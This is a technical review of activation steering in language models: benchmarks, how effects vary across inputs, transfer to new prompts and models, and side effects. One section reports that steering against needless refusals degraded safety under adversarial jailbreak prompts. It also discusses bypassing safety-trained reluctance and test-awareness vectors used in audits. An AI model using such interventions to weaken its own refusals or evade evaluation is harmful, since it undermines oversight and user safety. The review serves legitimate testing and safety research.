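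The two results are compatible because AxBench's score leaves out knowledge, mathematics and safety. As of October 2026, interventions can make a model express a concept more strongly than a good prompt does, but they have not done so without causing more damage than the prompt. Trained interventions generally achieve stronger expression for the same damage than interventions built from simple averages. The overall damage score depends on how one weights its parts, so an operator who never needs mathematics might reasonably rank the methods differently.

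### Traits and identities

Averages over hundreds of concepts hide large differences between kinds of behaviour. Bas and Novak compared steering with prompting on 50 behaviours, the same ones for which activation separation failed to predict steering success. Steering scored slightly higher than a prompted Llama on personality traits (90.8 against 87.9 out of 100) and on misaligned behaviours such as deception and sycophancy (71.3 against 69.4). It scored much lower on stock characters such as pirates (67.1 against 88.7) and on public figures (51.4 against 89.1).

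Individual behaviours differed even more. Steering scored over 60 points higher than prompting on hallucination, and it also scored much higher on power-seeking and sycophancy. For named people such as Marie Curie and professions such as doctor, it scored 40 to 60 points lower. Bas and Novak conclude that a vector can change a model's disposition but can't supply facts. A Marie Curie vector might make replies sound scientific without mentioning radium or her biography, while a prompt containing her name lets the model draw on what it knows about her.

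The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. Steered replies averaged 49.3 for coherence and prompted ones about 88, so the two methods weren't compared at similar coherence. Incoherence makes a reply less convincing as Marie Curie, and a judge may well mistake it for hallucination, which would exaggerate both steering's weakness on identities and its advantage on hallucination. The prompts were also a single line that assigned the model a role, less careful than AxBench's. Safety training may also make models reluctant to hallucinate or seek power on request, in which case the vector's advantage would come from bypassing that reluctance. All the steering was at one layer of one model, so steering at other layers might produce the missing identities.

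### The cost in accuracy

A coherence score measures how a reply reads, not whether it is correct. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) measured correctness directly when they tested Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire. The user describes a behaviour, and the tool finds sparse autoencoder latents that distinguish examples of it and sets their activity. The researchers asked two Llama models 171 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, an academic test covering 57 subjects, while steering them towards 14 styles such as humorous, concise or empathetic. A judge rated the written reasoning on five-point scales for coherence and for the requested behaviour.

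| Model | Condition | Accuracy | Coherence | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | No steering | 64.1% | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| 8B | Prompt | 66.2% | 4.6 | 3.0 |
| 8B | Auto Steer | 46.3% | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| 8B | Both | 52.9% | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| 70B | No steering | 85.5% | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| 70B | Prompt | 86.9% | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| 70B | Auto Steer | 73.4% | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| 70B | Both | 79.0% | 4.4 | 3.3 |

Auto Steer produced more of the requested behaviour than the prompt did, but it lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points on the smaller model and 13.5 on the larger. The worst case was a request to be educational and accessible, where the smaller model scored 24.7%, about what it would get by guessing among four options. Some of these errors may not reflect lost knowledge, because replies with no valid answer also counted as wrong.

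The figures don't show that prompting is better at every strength, because Sprejer and colleagues tested only the vendor's default setting. They say that a weaker one might keep more of the accuracy. The prompt also hardly changed the larger model's behaviour (3.11 against 3.09), so it's no surprise that it did no harm. The experiment is a good warning to anyone who plans to use the default, but SteerScope's curves are better evidence for the general claim that stronger effects come with more damage.

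### Whether interpretable latents steer better

If sparse autoencoders with easier-to-interpret latents also steered better, researchers could improve control by improving interpretability. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do, using 90 autoencoders trained on three models with five designs and six levels of sparsity. To score interpretability, they had a judge model describe each latent from example texts, then use the description to predict which new texts would activate the latent. They measured steering with AxBench's score.

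An autoencoder's interpretability score only weakly predicted how well it steered, with a rank correlation of 0.30. In a random pair of the autoencoders, the more interpretable one was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest autoencoders, at 0.54, and disappeared among the densest.

The relation is weak partly because the score covers only what activates a latent, not its effect on the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* found that most latents do well on one of these and poorly on the other. Wang and colleagues therefore selected latents by their effect on the output. They amplified each latent, measured how much the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens changed, and kept the latents with the largest changes. This raised the steering score from 0.13 to 0.33 on Gemma-2-2B and from 0.14 to 0.29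 on Gemma-2-9B. These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the team tried several subsets of latents and kept the best subset for each autoencoder.

They report that the correlation with interpretability vanished after this selection (−0.07). However, this second figure relates interpretability to the percentage *gain* from selection, not to the steering score itself. An autoencoder that steered well to begin with had less room to improve, so the correlation could be near zero even if the more interpretable autoencoders still steered better afterwards. The safer conclusion is that interpretability doesn't predict how much an autoencoder will benefit from selection.

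### When a prompt is not enough

Supporters of interventions answer all of these comparisons by arguing that typed text can override a prompt but cannot cancel a vector. A user can tell the model to ignore its prompt, and a web page that the model reads can contain instructions that override it. Wu and colleagues and Heyman and Vandeputte all mention this vulnerability as a motive for steering. On this view, an intervention that only equals a prompt on AxBench may still be more useful.

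AxBench can't answer this question, because its instructions never tell the model to drop the concept. A direct test would give a prompted model and a steered model the same message telling them to stop, then compare how much of the behaviour remains when their outputs are equally coherent. The steered model might also comply, because a user's message can move the activations to a point where the vector is too weak to produce the behaviour, as in the two-dimensional example.

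Indirect evidence suggests that prompts leave room for improvement even when nobody attacks them. In Heyman and Vandeputte's formatting test, a prompted Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, followed 72.5% of the instructions. Adding a trained single-layer intervention to the prompt raised this to 89.8% and lowered coherence by about two points out of 100. On Gemma-2-9B, the same combination raised compliance from 85.7% to 93.1% with almost no loss of coherence. Combining a prompt with an intervention doesn't always help. In Sprejer and colleagues' experiment on the 70-billion-parameter Llama, adding the prompt to Auto Steer weakened the requested behaviour, and accuracy was still eight points below that of the prompt alone.

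The case for interventions is stronger when instructions can't easily produce the behaviour being studied. For example, an auditor may want to know how a model acts when it doesn't suspect a test, but a prompt telling it not to suspect one would raise the suspicion. The auditors of Claude Sonnet 4.5 subtracted a vector instead. For this purpose, an intervention may be the best method available even if it loses to prompting on AxBench, and some loss of coherence may be acceptable in an audit even if it would be unacceptable in a product.

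## Measuring the effect input by input and on new kinds of input

AxBench and similar comparisons rank interventions by average score, which can hide inputs where an intervention does harm. A tester therefore has to record the effect on each input (claim 2) and then repeat the measurement on new kinds of input (claim 3).

### How an average hides reversed effects

Most studies of single inputs use multiple-choice questions, because these let the experimenter read the model's preference directly. Before choosing a token, a model gives every possible token a score, called a logit. Its preference for the answer that exhibits the behaviour is

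m = logit(answer with the behaviour) − logit(answer without it)

and the effect of a steering vector on one question is m with steering minus m without it. A positive effect is a push in the intended direction, and a negative effect is a reversed one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a vector has these effects on nine questions: 3, 2.5, 2, 2, 1.5, 1, −0.5, −1 and −1.5. Then

mean = 9/9 = 1.0

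standard deviation = √(21/9) ≈ 1.5

share reversed = 3/9 ≈ 33%

A second vector that adds exactly 1.0 on every question has the same mean, no spread and no reversals. Asking more questions won't reveal the difference if the tester reports only the mean and its standard error. If the first vector were tested on 500 questions with the same spread of effects, the standard error would be 1.5/√500 ≈ 0.07, and the mean would look very well established even though a third of the questions moved the wrong way.

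A push in either direction may or may not change the answer. If the model chooses between only two answers, the probability of the answer that shows the behaviour is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). If m rises from −4 to −1 on a question, that probability goes from 2% to 27%, so the model will usually still give the old answer. If m falls from 0.5 to −0.5, the probability goes from 62% to 38%, and the more likely answer changes. The tester should therefore also count how many answers changed in each direction.

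### Reversals across forty behaviours

Early papers on steering vectors reported average effects. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) were the first to measure how the effect varied from input to input. They used 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions, most of them written by a language model to probe traits such as narcissism, political opinions or willingness to accept a change of goals. For each dataset, they built a difference-in-means vector from 40% of the questions and tested it on another 50%, using both Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat.

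They applied each vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, plotted the preference m against the strength, and fitted a straight line. The slope is their measure of steerability. A slope of 2 means raising the strength by 1 raises the preference by about 2, and a negative slope means the vector has the opposite of its intended effect.

Within every dataset the slopes varied widely from question to question. Some were negative, meaning the vector pushed the model away from the intended behaviour, and in several datasets this happened on almost half of the questions. For willingness to accept a neutral change of goals, most slopes clustered around one positive value, but for preferring a small reward now over a larger one later, they formed two clusters, so the average described hardly any question well.

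Part of the variation comes from the answer labels. Tan and colleagues balanced their data so that the answer showing the behaviour was (A) as often as (B), and "Yes" as often as "No", but the vectors still worked better for one label than for the other. The neutral-goals vector had more effect when the behaviour was answer (B), and a vector for self-awareness had more effect when it was (A). In some datasets the label accounted for much of the variation between questions, while in others most of the variation remained unexplained. Correcting for the model's general preference for one letter wouldn't remove this bias, because the label affects how far the vector shifts the model's answer, not what the answer was before steering. A tester can at least detect the bias by asking every question twice, with the labels swapped the second time.

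The slope also has a weakness, because it combines the effects of adding and subtracting the vector. In the sycophancy experiment by Panickssery and colleagues, for example, both adding and subtracting the vector lowered sycophancy. Subtracting it lowered sycophancy more, so a line through the results would still slope upwards. Someone who plans to use a vector in only one direction should measure its effect in that direction, at the strength they will use.

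### When the instructions change

Tan and colleagues also tested whether a vector keeps working when the surrounding prompt changes. They added a sentence that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, either in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) or before the user's question. For the belief that nobody is watching, the sentence was "You believe you are not being watched by humans" or its opposite. In two of the four tests, they built the vector with the normal prompt and tested it with the sentence added to the user's message. In the other two, they built it with a system prompt that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour and tested it with a user message that did the opposite.

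Vectors that worked well under the original prompt usually worked well under the changed one, with a rank correlation between the two slopes of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. But a rank correlation measures only how well the order of the datasets is preserved. If every slope fell by half, it would still be 1. On average the slopes did fall, particularly for Qwen, and they fell far more for a few behaviours than for the rest.

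To separate a vector that transfers badly from a behaviour that is hard to steer, Tan and colleagues divided one slope by another:

relative steerability = slope of the old vector on the new inputs / slope of a vector built on the new inputs

Suppose a vector built on plain questions has a slope of 0.6 when the user discourages the behaviour. If a second vector, built under that condition, has a slope of 1.5, the ratio of the first slope to the second is 0.4, and the first vector has missed most of the achievable effect. If the second slope is also 0.6, the ratio is 1, so the first vector has transferred perfectly and the behaviour is hard to steer under that condition. The ratio becomes meaningless when the second slope is close to zero, so Tan and colleagues left out cases where that slope was below 0.25.

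Transfer was better when the unsteered model already behaved similarly under both prompts, but the relation was weak (the rank correlation between the ratio and the difference in behaviour was −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen). They regard this as a problem for the whole approach, because people mostly want a vector that produces behaviour the model doesn't normally show.

These tests cover a mild shift, in which only one sentence was new and the model still answered the same questions by choosing between two labels. The comparison also uses each dataset's average slope, so a vector could keep its average under the new prompt while failing on a different set of questions.

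### From one model to another

A method that worked on one model may do nothing on another. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three methods other than difference-in-means vectors on up to 36 models from 14 families, with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters. The original papers had each used only a handful of models. Two of the methods, function vectors and task vectors, compress a few worked examples of a task, such as giving the opposite of a word, into one vector, which is meant to make the model perform the task without seeing the examples. The third, DoLa, changes the output probabilities by comparing the model's predictions at the last layer with those at an earlier layer and favouring the tokens that gained most in between, on the theory that factual knowledge enters in the later layers.

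DoLa's inventors had reported results only for the first generation of Llama. Da Silva and colleagues ran it on ten models and kept the best setting for each, which favours the method. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, accuracy rose from 26% to 32% on the original 7-billion-parameter Llama and from 23% to 26% on Pythia, an older research model. It didn't change on Llama 3 or Mistral, and it fell from 44% to 39% on the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2. On a second TruthfulQA measure, DoLa's inventors had reported a rise from 0.41 to 0.64, but they had left out a normalisation step. With that step included, the score rose only to 0.52.

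The team then looked for the reason inside the models. In the ones they examined, the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers both stayed low through the early layers and rose sharply at the same layer. A comparison with an early layer therefore contains little information about which answer is true, and the theory behind DoLa is probably wrong for these models. The effect of function and task vectors also varied greatly between models, and many models showed no improvement.

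This is compatible with Tan and colleagues' finding that steerability depends mostly on the dataset. Across the 40 datasets, the slopes on Llama and Qwen had a rank correlation of 0.77 under the original prompts and 0.59 under the changed ones. A behaviour that is easier to steer than others on one model therefore tends to be easier on another. But a given method may still have no useful effect on the second model, so it has to be tested there.

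### Agreement and separation in the training data

If steerability depends mostly on the dataset, some property of the dataset might predict it. Braun looked for one in his thesis (finished in June 2025, published in February 2026). He used Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 of the behaviour datasets, with 250 pairs to build each vector and 500 questions to test it. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of all questions, ranging from 3% to 50% by behaviour. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) is a shorter paper on the same experiments, so it doesn't independently confirm the results.

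The first property that predicted reliability was agreement between the training pairs. Each pair i gives a difference Δᵢ between the activations for the two answers, and the steering vector v is the average of these differences. Agreement is the average cosine similarity between them and v:

agreement = mean of (Δᵢ·v) / (|Δᵢ| |v|)

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. If two differences are (3, 4) and (3, −4), their average is (3, 0), and each has a cosine of 3/5 = 0.6 with it. Averaging cancels the parts on which the two pairs disagree, so the vector gives each input only part of the shift between its own two answers. In Braun's data, behaviours with higher agreement had larger average effects and fewer reversals.

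The cancellation also shortens the steering vector v. When all differences have the same length, dividing the length of v by that length gives the agreement exactly, as in the example (3/5). Braun found that individual differences were about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable behaviours and more than four times as long for the least steerable. Lengths varied little within a dataset, so these ratios imply agreement of roughly 0.5 and below 0.25, respectively. Even for the most steerable behaviours, the difference for a typical training pair pointed about 60 degrees away from the steering vector.

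This measure overstates agreement in small datasets because each difference is part of the average it is compared with. Even N completely unrelated differences of equal length have an agreement of about 1/√N. That is a negligible 0.06 with 250 pairs, but 0.32 with ten, which could be mistaken for a real signal. Computing the vector on one half of the pairs and the agreement on the other half avoids the problem.

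The second property was separation along the vector. Project every training activation onto v, and call the results p₊ for answers with the behaviour and p₋ for answers without it. The discriminability index is

d′ = |mean(p₊) − mean(p₋)| / √(½(var(p₊) + var(p₋)))

If two groups have means of 1 and −1 and each has a standard deviation of 0.5, d′ is 4 and the groups barely overlap. If the standard deviation is 2, d′ is 1, and a cutoff halfway between the means misclassifies about 31% of the examples, assuming both groups follow a bell curve. A higher d′ went with larger effects and fewer reversals.

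The projection has to be onto the steering vector itself. When Braun used a direction learned by a linear classifier instead, he separated the two groups almost completely, even for behaviours that were hard to steer reliably. Perfect classification is therefore no evidence of reliable steering, which fits the poor results of linear probes on AxBench.

A tester can use agreement to compare behaviours within one prompt format, but not to choose between formats. Braun compared seven formats, which differed in whether the prompt contained an instruction, five worked examples or an answer already filled in. The vectors they produced for the same behaviour had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, so some were almost perpendicular, yet no format was clearly better, and each reversed between 29% and 43% of questions. Adding an instruction raised agreement a great deal. With an instruction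 and no filled-in answer, ten pairs gave nearly the same vector as 500, probably because the same two instructions contributed the same difference to every pair. This made the vector stable without making it more reliable.

The format also affected which questions failed. The seven vectors' effects on individual questions were often only weakly correlated, and some were negatively correlated. The inputs on which one vector fails are therefore a poor guide to where its replacement will fail, so the tester has to repeat the whole measurement after rebuilding a vector.

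Braun's explanation is that a single direction approximates some behaviours badly. If so, a more flexible, perhaps non-linear, intervention may be worth trying on those behaviours. The explanation is plausible, but his evidence is correlational, as he points out, and comes from one model.

### Predicting success before deployment

In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (September 2026) tested such predictors more broadly, on six models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families and 38 datasets on personality, truthfulness and safety. For every combination of dataset and layer, they used one half of the dataset to build the vector and compute four measures, then measured the slope on the other half.

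One measure was Braun's agreement. Another was a signal-to-noise ratio,

SNR = |v|² / (total variance of h₊ + total variance of h₋)

where the total variance adds up the variance along every dimension of the activations. It resembles d′ squared, except that d′ counts only the scatter along the steering vector and SNR counts the scatter in all directions. Manifold capacity measures how few random dimensions are enough to keep the two groups of activations separable. Intrinsic dimension estimates how many dimensions the differences between paired activations really occupy.

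| Measure | Pearson correlation with slope (six models) | Rank correlation with slope |
|---|---|---|
| SNR | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.62 to 0.79 |
| Agreement | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.64 to 0.81 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.54 to 0.66 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 | −0.08 to 0.29 |

There is little reason to prefer either SNR or agreement as a predictor. Bhattarai and Alhanai call SNR the best, but agreement had a slightly higher rank correlation on all six models. SNR's rank correlation was still 0.72 after they controlled for the layer, so differences between layers don't fully explain it. It fell to 0.56 after they controlled for the dataset, so SNR is a weaker guide to choosing a layer for one behaviour than to choosing between behaviours.

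They also built artificial activations that mixed a known true direction with random others. SNR had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the computed vector matched the true direction, and little or no relation to how crowded the space was. This supports the idea that a low SNR means the averaging has missed the direction, at least when the activations are built to have a single true direction. Braun's results cast doubt on whether a real model has one for sycophancy.

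These measures are useful for screening and take little compute. A rank correlation of 0.62 to 0.79 means that, of two randomly chosen cases, the one with the higher SNR also has the higher slope roughly 72% to 80% of the time, assuming bell-shaped distributions. The measures are much less useful as a guarantee. The slope describes the average effect, so Bhattarai and Alhanai didn't test whether SNR predicts the share of inputs on which the effect is reversed. The test questions also came from the same datasets as the training questions, so a high SNR predicts success on familiar inputs but may not predict it on unfamiliar ones.

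*What Can We Actually Steer?*, by contrast, found that separation didn't predict steering success. That study measured plain distance, which ignores scatter, and scored written replies instead of logits. Either difference could explain the disagreement. Until someone computes agreement and SNR for vectors and tests them on free text, the sensible use of the predictors is to reject weak candidates before running a full test.

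### Building a test set of new kinds of input

A good shifted test set changes one thing at a time. The tester starts with a few hundred situations that should bring out the behaviour and writes several versions of each, changing only the topic, format, language, conversation length or type of task. The vector, layer and strength stay the same. The tester can then compare the effect between versions of the same situation and attribute a drop to the one thing that changed.

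Every version needs a run without steering, since the model's ordinary behaviour may differ between, for example, English and Hindi. Building a second vector on some of the new inputs is also worthwhile, because it lets the tester compute relative steerability. Without that measure, the tester can't tell whether to look for better training data or give up on steering that behaviour in Hindi. Estimating a reversed share of about 10% to within three percentage points takes roughly 385 independent situations for each kind of shift. The results should be reported separately for each kind, because an overall average would again hide the one that fails. The same runs can provide a first measure of damage to related behaviour.

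Each kind of shift has its own difficulties.

A sycophancy vector built from political questions should be tested on medical, legal and technical ones. Randomly splitting one dataset doesn't test whether the vector works on new topics, because both halves contain the same topics.

The important change of format is from choosing a letter to writing a reply. Tan and colleagues relied on earlier findings that steering effects in the two formats generally agree, but that agreement is also an average. Sampling written replies also adds noise. Suppose steering lowers the probability of a sycophantic reply from 50% to 30% on every input. A tester who samples ten replies per input with steering and ten without will see an apparent reversal on about 12% of inputs and no change on another 12%. Logits don't have this sampling noise, so the share of inputs that appear reversed isn't comparable between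 multiple choice and free text unless the tester samples many replies to each input.

Prompts translated to test an intervention in another language should preserve the original situation, and a speaker of that language should check that the behaviour still means the same thing. Flattery and politeness in particular differ between cultures, so a judge model may score the same reply differently in two languages.

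In a long conversation, a steered model's earlier replies become part of its input and may reinforce the behaviour independently of the steering vector. To separate the two effects, the tester can compare a conversation steered from the start with one steered only from the twentieth turn.

In agentic tasks, the model works through many steps, calling tools and reading files or web pages, and most of its input is unlike the questions used to build the vector. Small failure rates also add up. If a vector works on 95% of steps and the steps are independent, only 36% of twenty-step tasks will have no failures (0.95²⁰). The tester should score whole tasks as well as steps.

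Research has covered this list unevenly. Added instructions have the best evidence, from 40 datasets and two models. Free text comes next, since Panickssery and colleagues and several later groups scored written replies, though they mostly reported averages. Tan and colleagues, Braun, and Bhattarai and Alhanai all used multiple-choice questions that the model answered with a single token. None of them tested a vector in a language other than the one it was built in, followed a steered model through a long conversation, or gave it tools. Companies now deploy models in all of these ways, so an operator who plans to steer one will have to run most of these tests without published results for comparison.

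## Checking side effects in ordinary use and under pressure

An intervention can work on every new kind of input and still have harmful side effects. A vector that stops a model refusing harmless requests is of little use if the model also starts answering dangerous ones. Claim 4 concerns side effects, and claim 5 concerns inputs chosen to cause trouble. A tester should check the two together, because some side effects barely appear until the model receives such inputs.

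### Three kinds of specificity

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, divide specificity into three parts. General specificity means that the model stays fluent and does as well as before on unrelated tasks. Control specificity means that a closely related behaviour, which they call the control property, stays intact. Robust specificity means that the control property stays intact when the inputs change, for example when a user tries to get around the model's safeguards. They measure all three in the same way:

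Δ = m(steered model) − m(unsteered model)

Higher values of the score m are better, so a negative Δ means damage. If a model safely handles 97 out of 100 harmful requests before steering and 93 afterwards, Δ is −0.04.

The control property should be one that the intervention could plausibly damage while succeeding at its own task. For a vector meant to reduce needless refusals, the obvious choice is whether the model still refuses harmful requests. A general-knowledge test is no substitute, because a model that answers every dangerous question may still score as well on it as before.

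Robust specificity also differs from success on new kinds of input. A vector might reduce needless refusals equally well in English and Hindi, and so pass the tests for claim 3, but also make the model less likely to refuse dangerous requests in both languages. Goyal and Daumé reviewed 12 earlier papers on steering methods and benchmarks. Eight measured fluency or general performance, two looked at a control property (one of them only partly), and none tested a control property under pressure.

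### Steering against needless refusals

Models trained to refuse harmful requests often refuse harmless ones that resemble them, such as a question about making a realistic prop knife for a play. Goyal and Daumé used five methods to reduce this problem, called overrefusal, in four open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Three of them, difference in means, linear probes and ReFT-r1, had also appeared on AxBench. The fourth, a supervised steering vector, is trained to make the model more likely to write the desired replies. The fifth, partial orthogonalisation, computes one direction for refusing harmless requests and another for refusing harmful ones, removes some of the first direction's overlap with the second, and ablates what remains of the first.

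The set-up gave all five methods a fair chance of preserving safety. The training data included harmful requests paired with refusals. For the methods with adjustable strength, Goyal and Daumé chose the value that best separated compliance with harmless requests from compliance with harmful ones. They also intervened at a single layer and token position to limit disruption. Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful content, scored the replies. For the pressure test, they combined each of 100 harmful requests with each of 25 adversarial prompts from an existing collection, for 2,500 inputs.

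The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B. The first row gives the unsteered scores and the other rows give Δ.

| Method | Harmless requests answered | Harder harmless requests answered | General knowledge | Mathematics | Safety, plain harmful requests | Safety, adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| Difference in means | +0.08 | +0.15 | −0.07 | +0.05 | −0.04 | −0.28 |
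| Linear probe | +0.10 | +0.32 | 0.00 | +0.02 | −0.10 | −0.30 |
| Supervised vector | +0.04 | −0.21 | −0.08 | +0.03 | +0.01 | −0.19 |
| ReFT-r1 | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.03 | −0.23 |
| Partial orthogonalisation | +0.09 | +0.57 | −0.01 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.25 |

Most of the methods had the intended effect. The linear probe, which steered worst on AxBench, was among the best here, so a poor average over 500 concepts doesn't rule a method out for a particular behaviour. The methods mostly preserved general abilities, unlike Auto Steer. The losses of 0.07 and 0.08 in general knowledge scores were not statistically significant, though an operator would want a larger test before dismissing them. The clear exception was the supervised vector on Qwen 2.5 7B, which lowered the general knowledge score from 0.62 to 0.33.

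On plain harmful requests, safety changed by between −0.10 and +0.01, and only the linear probe's loss was significant, so the other four methods would have passed a test limited to these requests. Under the adversarial prompts, safety fell by 0.19 to 0.30 from 0.55, a relative loss of 35% to 55%. The losses were smaller on the other models (0.05 to 0.18 on Qwen, 0.08 to 0.15 on the 3-billion-parameter Llama and 0.10 to 0.16 on Gemma), but safety under adversarial prompts fell in all 20 combinations of model and method. Including the harmful requests in the training data gave little protection, since leaving them out made little difference.

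Part of the contrast between the two safety columns comes from the scale. Near 0.97, a score is so close to the maximum that even a considerable shift in the model changes few replies, while near 0.55 the same shift changes many. Converting the scores to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), roughly corrects for this. For difference in means, the log-odds of a safe reply fell by 0.9 on plain requests and by 1.2 under pressure. For the linear probe, they fell by 1.6 on plain requests and by 1.3 under pressure. On this model, each vector therefore had about the same effect in both conditions, but the plain test was too easy to show it fully. A tester could catch some of this damage without adversarial prompts by using harmful requests that the unsteered model only just refuses, or by measuring the logits for refusal instead of counting refusals.

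The scale doesn't fully explain the difference between the plain and adversarial results. On Gemma, all five methods made the model slightly safer on plain harmful requests (+0.04) but less safe on adversarial prompts. Correcting for an easy test can't turn a gain into a loss, so the adversarial prompts must have revealed an effect that the plain requests did not.

The methods that reduced overrefusal most on the familiar test set also tended to lose the most safety under pressure. This makes the five methods hard to rank, because each has only one result and they reduced overrefusal by different amounts. The supervised vector lost the least safety on Llama 8B, but it also reduced overrefusal the least and made the model refuse more of the harder harmless requests. A fair ranking would need curves that plot benefit against damage, like those in SteerScope.

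### Pressure without an attacker

In the second experiment, Goyal and Daumé steered the same four models to follow a supplied passage when it contradicts what they learned in training. Many systems retrieve a passage and give it to the model with the user's question, but the model may ignore the passage and answer from memory.

In one example, the question is who won the American college basketball championship in 1994. The correct answer from memory is Arkansas. If a passage supplied with the question says Duke won that year, a faithful model should answer Duke. The model should still answer Arkansas if the passage only mentions that Kentucky won in 1996, because that is irrelevant. The target behaviour is following the Duke passage. The control property is answering correctly with no passage, and the robustness test adds the irrelevant passage.

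| Llama 3.1 8B | No steering | Range of Δ over five methods |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a passage that contradicts memory | 0.35 | +0.17 to +0.22 |
| Correct with no passage | 0.49 | −0.06 to +0.03 |
| Correct with an irrelevant passage | 0.46 | −0.25 to −0.21 |

Steering barely affected the model's recall when there was no passage, but roughly halved its accuracy when the passage was irrelevant. Accuracy with an irrelevant passage fell in all 20 combinations here too. On Gemma, it started at 0.14 and fell by between 0.10 and 0.13, to nearly zero.

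The most likely explanation is that the vectors made the models answer from any passage they were given. The training data included passages that answered the question and questions with no passage, but no irrelevant passages, so training did not discourage this. The score doesn't establish this explanation because it counts only exact matches with the correct answer, so a model that answered "Kentucky" and one that declined to answer would both be marked wrong. Counting how often the steered models gave the answer from the irrelevant passage would distinguish the two cases.

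Search tools routinely return irrelevant passages. Goyal and Daumé treat such passages as adversarial, but for the operator of a retrieval system, a test with them shows how the model behaves in ordinary use.

### Why disguised requests move with harmless ones

Goyal and Daumé attribute the loss of safety to where disguised requests lie among the model's activations. As an invented example, suppose a model computes a single refusal score and refuses whenever it is above zero, and an intervention against overrefusal subtracts 2 from every score.

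| Request | Reading before | Reading after | Reply after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful | 5 | 3 | Refusal |
| Disguised harmful | 1 | −1 | Answer |
| Harmless but resembling a harmful one | 1 | −1 | Answer |
| Ordinary harmless | −4 | −6 | Answer |

The intervention fixes the overrefusal in the third row and passes the plain test in the first, but it also makes the model answer the disguised request. Changing its strength wouldn't help, because the disguised request and the wrongly refused one have the same reading along the current direction. Separating them would require a second direction along which they differ.

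The evidence for this account is a plot of activations from layer 20 of Qwen 2.5 7B, taken at the last token of each input, with similar plots for the other models. Goyal and Daumé plotted the first two principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. Harmful requests with an adversarial prompt lay much closer to the harmless requests than plain harmful ones did. The plot shows the model before steering, so the adversarial prompt itself moves the activations towards the harmless group. Steering towards compliance would then push these requests towards compliance too, as in the example.

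However, two components leave out nearly all of a space with thousands of dimensions. The points (1, 2, 0) and (1, 2, 9) coincide in a plot of their first two coordinates. The analysis also selects the directions along which activations vary most, and later layers may depend on a direction with little variation. The plot therefore can't show that disguised and harmless requests are inseparable, or that every steering method must fail on them. A better test of separability would be to train a linear probe on the full activations to tell disguised requests from wrongly refused ones. Even a perfect probe might not provide a good steering direction, given the predict/control discrepancy.

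The plot also shows only a correlation. A causal test would move the activations of disguised requests back towards those of plain harmful ones and check whether the model starts refusing again. Goyal and Daumé didn't report such a test.

The token at which activations are measured also matters. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) compared activations at the end of the user's instruction with those at the end of the formatting tokens that follow it. At the first position, activations clustered by whether the request was harmful, and at the second by whether the model refused it. A plot made at the last token may therefore mostly reflect whether the model is about to refuse. If so, disguised harmful requests would lie near harmless ones because the model is about to answer both, though it might still represent the difference in harmfulness a few tokens earlier. An intervention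 that used the earlier representation could perhaps preserve refusals of harmful requests.

### Entanglement

When changing one behaviour also changes others, researchers call the behaviours entangled. Refusal is only one case. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, applied five steering methods to three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, aiming at refusal, hallucination or bias, and measured what happened in nine areas of behaviour. Their entanglement score is

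entanglement = √(mean of Δ² over the tests outside the target area)

Squaring the changes stops gains and losses from cancelling. If one score rises by 0.1 and another falls by 0.1, the average change is zero but the entanglement is 0.1.

Reasoning was the least affected area, with entanglement below 2% whichever behaviour was steered. Social behaviour, such as flattering the user, and moral and political judgement were affected most, by more than 10% on Llama 3.1 8B and about 5% on the other two models. Steering against hallucination shifted political answers to the left on one model and to the right on another. These results suggest that reasoning tests, a standard check on steering, cover the area where damage is least likely.

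*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) covered more behaviours in ordinary use, measuring how steering each of about 50 behaviours affected 67 behaviours in total, on three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Between a third and a half of the possible side effects, or 22 to 33 for each steered behaviour, were statistically significant. The typical one was modest, at 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4, but steering in random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points. Many of the effects followed one pattern, in which replies became either longer and more explanatory or terser.

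Side effects are usually explained by superposition, in which directions overlap, so pushing along one also moves others. Siu and colleagues offer this only as a hypothesis, since nobody has isolated the overlapping directions behind each side effect. Ong and colleagues found a reason to doubt the simplest version, which is that the overlap between two directions is the same whichever one is steered, but the side effects often differed. On one model, steering towards thoroughness made replies disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made them less thorough. Among pairs where both effects were significant, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. The way later layers process the push must therefore matter too.

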